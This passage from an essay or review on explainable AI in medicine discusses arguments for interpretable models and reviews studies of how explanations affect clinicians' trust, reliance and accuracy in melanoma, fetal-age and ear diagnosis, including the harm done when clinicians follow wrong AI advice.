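Pierce and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that accuracy is enough to justify a treatment for today's patient, while causal explanations matter mainly because they improve the care of future patients. But they insist on clear definitions from the start. A review of models for predicting acute kidney injury found 44 different definitions of the condition. A doctor who doesn't know which definition a model uses can't tell what its warning means, even if the model is accurate. The same applies to the concepts in an explanation, since a score for "irregular streaks" is useful only if the dermatologist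 and the people who labelled the training images mean the same thing by it.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue in *Critical Engagement* that explanations are valuable because doctors can challenge them. They imagine a doctor who has decided on one treatment when a transparent system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that the ethnicity is associated with genetic dispositions for a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the association was a mistake and reject the advice. With an opaque system, she could only defer to the recommendation or reject it. Lim and colleagues regard this as one reason to prefer transparent systems, though an opaque system's greater accuracy could outweigh it. Their claim covers only explanations that closely match how the system actually works.

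### Grote's case for interpretable design

Grote asks what opacity prevents people from doing. He identifies two important goals in medicine: making sure that a network will work on new patients, and helping doctors make good decisions with it. On the first, he cites networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy but relied on text markers, the edges of the image and the position of patients' shoulders. On the second, he argues that a doctor who disagrees with a network needs to know whether its reasons are consistent with medical knowledge before she can decide whether to overrule it.

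He finds heatmaps too coarse for either purpose and validation insufficient on its own, so he favours models that are interpretable by design. He doesn't expect simple models such as decision trees to match deep networks on medical images, and prefers hybrids, which are deep networks with parts that people can interpret. Bottleneck models are hybrids of this kind, although his example compares images with prototypes. Barnett and colleagues built such a network, which judges masses in mammograms by comparing their edges with typical examples. They trained it using details that radiologists had marked in some of the images.

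The radiologists in that study reached an AUROC of 0.91, and the network scored about 0.07 lower. Grote calls this close, but the gap is considerable when deciding whether to take a biopsy. He acknowledges that the study does not show how an unrestricted network would have performed or whether the design reduces doctors' errors. His preference is partly a value judgment, since he would choose a model with stable, well-understood behaviour over one that performs brilliantly in some conditions and fails badly in others. But interpretable design does not guarantee stability, because even a bottleneck model's weights may not suit another hospital.

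### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Holm's argument about patients could succeed even if explanations had no effect on diagnoses. The arguments by Grote and by Lim and colleagues depend much more on whether doctors make better decisions when they have explanations, which researchers can test.

Such tests measure trust, reliance and accuracy, which are easy to confuse. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help someone achieve her goals in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the system influences her answer. Accuracy is separate from reliance, because relying on a system helps only when the system is right.

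Suppose an AI system classifies 100 moles as benign or malignant and gets 80 right. Without explanations, doctors accept 60 of the 80 correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. This gives 72 correct diagnoses, 60 from accepting correct answers and 12 from overruling wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 72 of the correct answers and 14 of the wrong ones, which gives 78 correct diagnoses. Reliance and accuracy both increase, but so does the number of patients whose doctor followed a wrong answer, from 8 to 14. A study that reported only average accuracy would not show this last increase.

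### Melanoma explanations in dermatologists' terms

Few explanations of AI for skin cancer use medical concepts. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers with explanations, of which only eight included text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists. Most of the papers used images, often Grad-CAM maps.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that distinguishes melanomas from moles and explains each diagnosis in dermatologists' terms. They agree with Ghassemi and her co-authors that validation is important, but think doctors also need explanations that close the interpretability gap. In an earlier large study of explainable AI for skin images, participants mostly ignored the explanations.

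In the study's three phases, dermatologists diagnosed lesions without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with both the diagnosis and its explanation. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports that there were 116 participants. The system's explanations agreed strongly with the dermatologists' own. Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, the explanations significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system.

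Neither increase shows that the dermatologists made better decisions. Doctors may trust a system more because it uses their vocabulary, even if the words have little to do with what the network computed. Researchers could test this by showing some participants explanations that sound equally professional but come from a different network. If those explanations raised trust just as much, their content would not be the reason.

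In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eye movements. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explainable AI than with standard AI, which was statistically significant. If melanomas and moles were equally common, this would mean about one more correct diagnosis in every 36 images. When the dermatologists disagreed with the system or a lesion was complex, their eyes also rested on the images more often, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort.

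This is the most direct evidence that explanations in medical terms can improve diagnosis. The effect is small, and it was measured on stored images, where a dermatologist cannot touch the lesion, ask how long it has been there or look at the patient's other moles. The 2.8 points are also an average, so dermatologists could have made more mistakes on images that the system got wrong.

### Estimating the age of a fetus

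Nicolson and colleagues measured trust, reliance and accuracy separately in the same clinicians. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a network's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images. The implied reasoning was that a fetus was, for example, 30 weeks old because it looked like a 30-week fetus in the training images. This is similar to a concept explanation, but users have to work out for themselves what the two images have in common.

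To measure reliance, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (network's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the network estimates 220 and she changes her answer to 213, she has moved 13 of the 20 days towards the network's estimate, so the weight is 0.65. They called reliance appropriate if she relied on the network when its estimate was better than her own and did not when it was worse.

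| Average result | Alone | With the network's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | Not applicable | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Weight of advice | Not applicable | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | Not applicable | 65.8% | 69.2% |

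The network's estimates clearly helped the clinicians. The explanations significantly increased only their confidence. The changes in error, reliance and trust, which fell, were small enough to be due to chance. The network alone had an average error of 9.4 days, and the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The averages and their spread are compatible with anything from an improvement of about six and a half days to a worsening of about four. The researchers compared the two stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a consistent change harder to detect. The clinicians also estimated age by eye, although they normally measure the fetus, so they may have deferred to the network more than usual.

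The individual results are more informative than the averages. After seeing the explanations, one clinician went from agreeing with the network on 49% of images to 98%, while another dropped from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians made larger errors with explanations than without them. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

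Some participants found the explanations confusing or noticed that the network's method differed from a clinician's, and one lost interest in what the network "thought". Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this mismatch reduced trust. The melanoma results suggest that explanations in familiar terms might avoid the problem. But if a network does use different evidence from a clinician, a familiar-sounding explanation would hide the difference, and clinicians might be right to trust the network less.

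### When the AI is wrong

An explanation does the most harm when it makes a wrong answer convincing. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment choices worse. Even a true explanation can have this effect. If a network correctly lists three irregular features of a harmless mole but wrongly concludes that it is a melanoma, a dermatologist who confirms all three may feel she has checked the diagnosis.

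Wrong advice is dangerous even without a persuasive explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. In these studies, incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, though experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it.

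In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment, dermatologists each classified 24 images alone and then again with AI support. Average accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. Correct advice raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, while incorrect advice lowered it by 7. With effects of that size, the AI has to be right more than 70% of the time to raise average accuracy.

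*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports a larger gap. Clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Part of the gap may exist because the cases the system got wrong were also harder for people. Clinicians tended to be more confident with the system on, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy.

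Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of them. They accepted its answer in 395 of those cases, and 95.9% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. In the 104 cases where they rejected its answer, only 31.7% were correct. After receiving AI support, clinicians corrected 384 errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Following bad advice can account for at most 13 of those 46, because in the other 33 the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's.

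To be useful, a concept explanation would have to make doctors less likely both to accept a wrong AI diagnosis and to reject a right one. To test this, researchers could give doctors the same AI diagnoses with and without concept scores, include enough wrong diagnoses, and count the two kinds of mistake separately. They would also need cases in which the concept scores are correct but the diagnosis is wrong, because doctors could not catch those errors by checking the scores against the image.
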